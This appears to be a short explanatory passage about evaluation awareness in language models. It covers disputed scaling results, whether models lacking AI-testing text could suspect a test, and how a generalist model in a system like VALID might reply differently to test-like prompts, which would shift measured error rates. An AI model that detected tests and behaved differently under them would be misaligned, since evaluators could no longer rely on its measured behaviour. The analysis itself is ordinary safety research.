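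Researchers disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported predictable growth across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested this claim on 11 models from three families and found no such regular growth. In two of the families, the internal signal peaked at an intermediate size or weakened as the models grew. Because there is no agreed trend among models of a billion parameters or more, there is no basis for extrapolating one to GPT-2.

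A Shakespeare model could not suspect a test, partly because it is small but also because the plays never mention language models or the people who evaluate them. Even a much larger model trained on the same text would have no examples to learn the idea from. The same should be true of a historical model before instruction tuning, if its date filter worked. To separate the effects of size and knowledge, researchers could train otherwise identical models on two versions of a broad corpus, one with all discussion of AI testing removed.

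In a system like VALID, the guide receives only the response, so it gives a text the same score in a test as in ordinary use. The generalist model receives the prompt and might reply differently if the prompt looks like a test. The false rejection rate and the share of off-topic replies that get through could then differ from the test results. The certificate for each forbidden text would still hold, because its proof does not depend on how the generalist generates replies.
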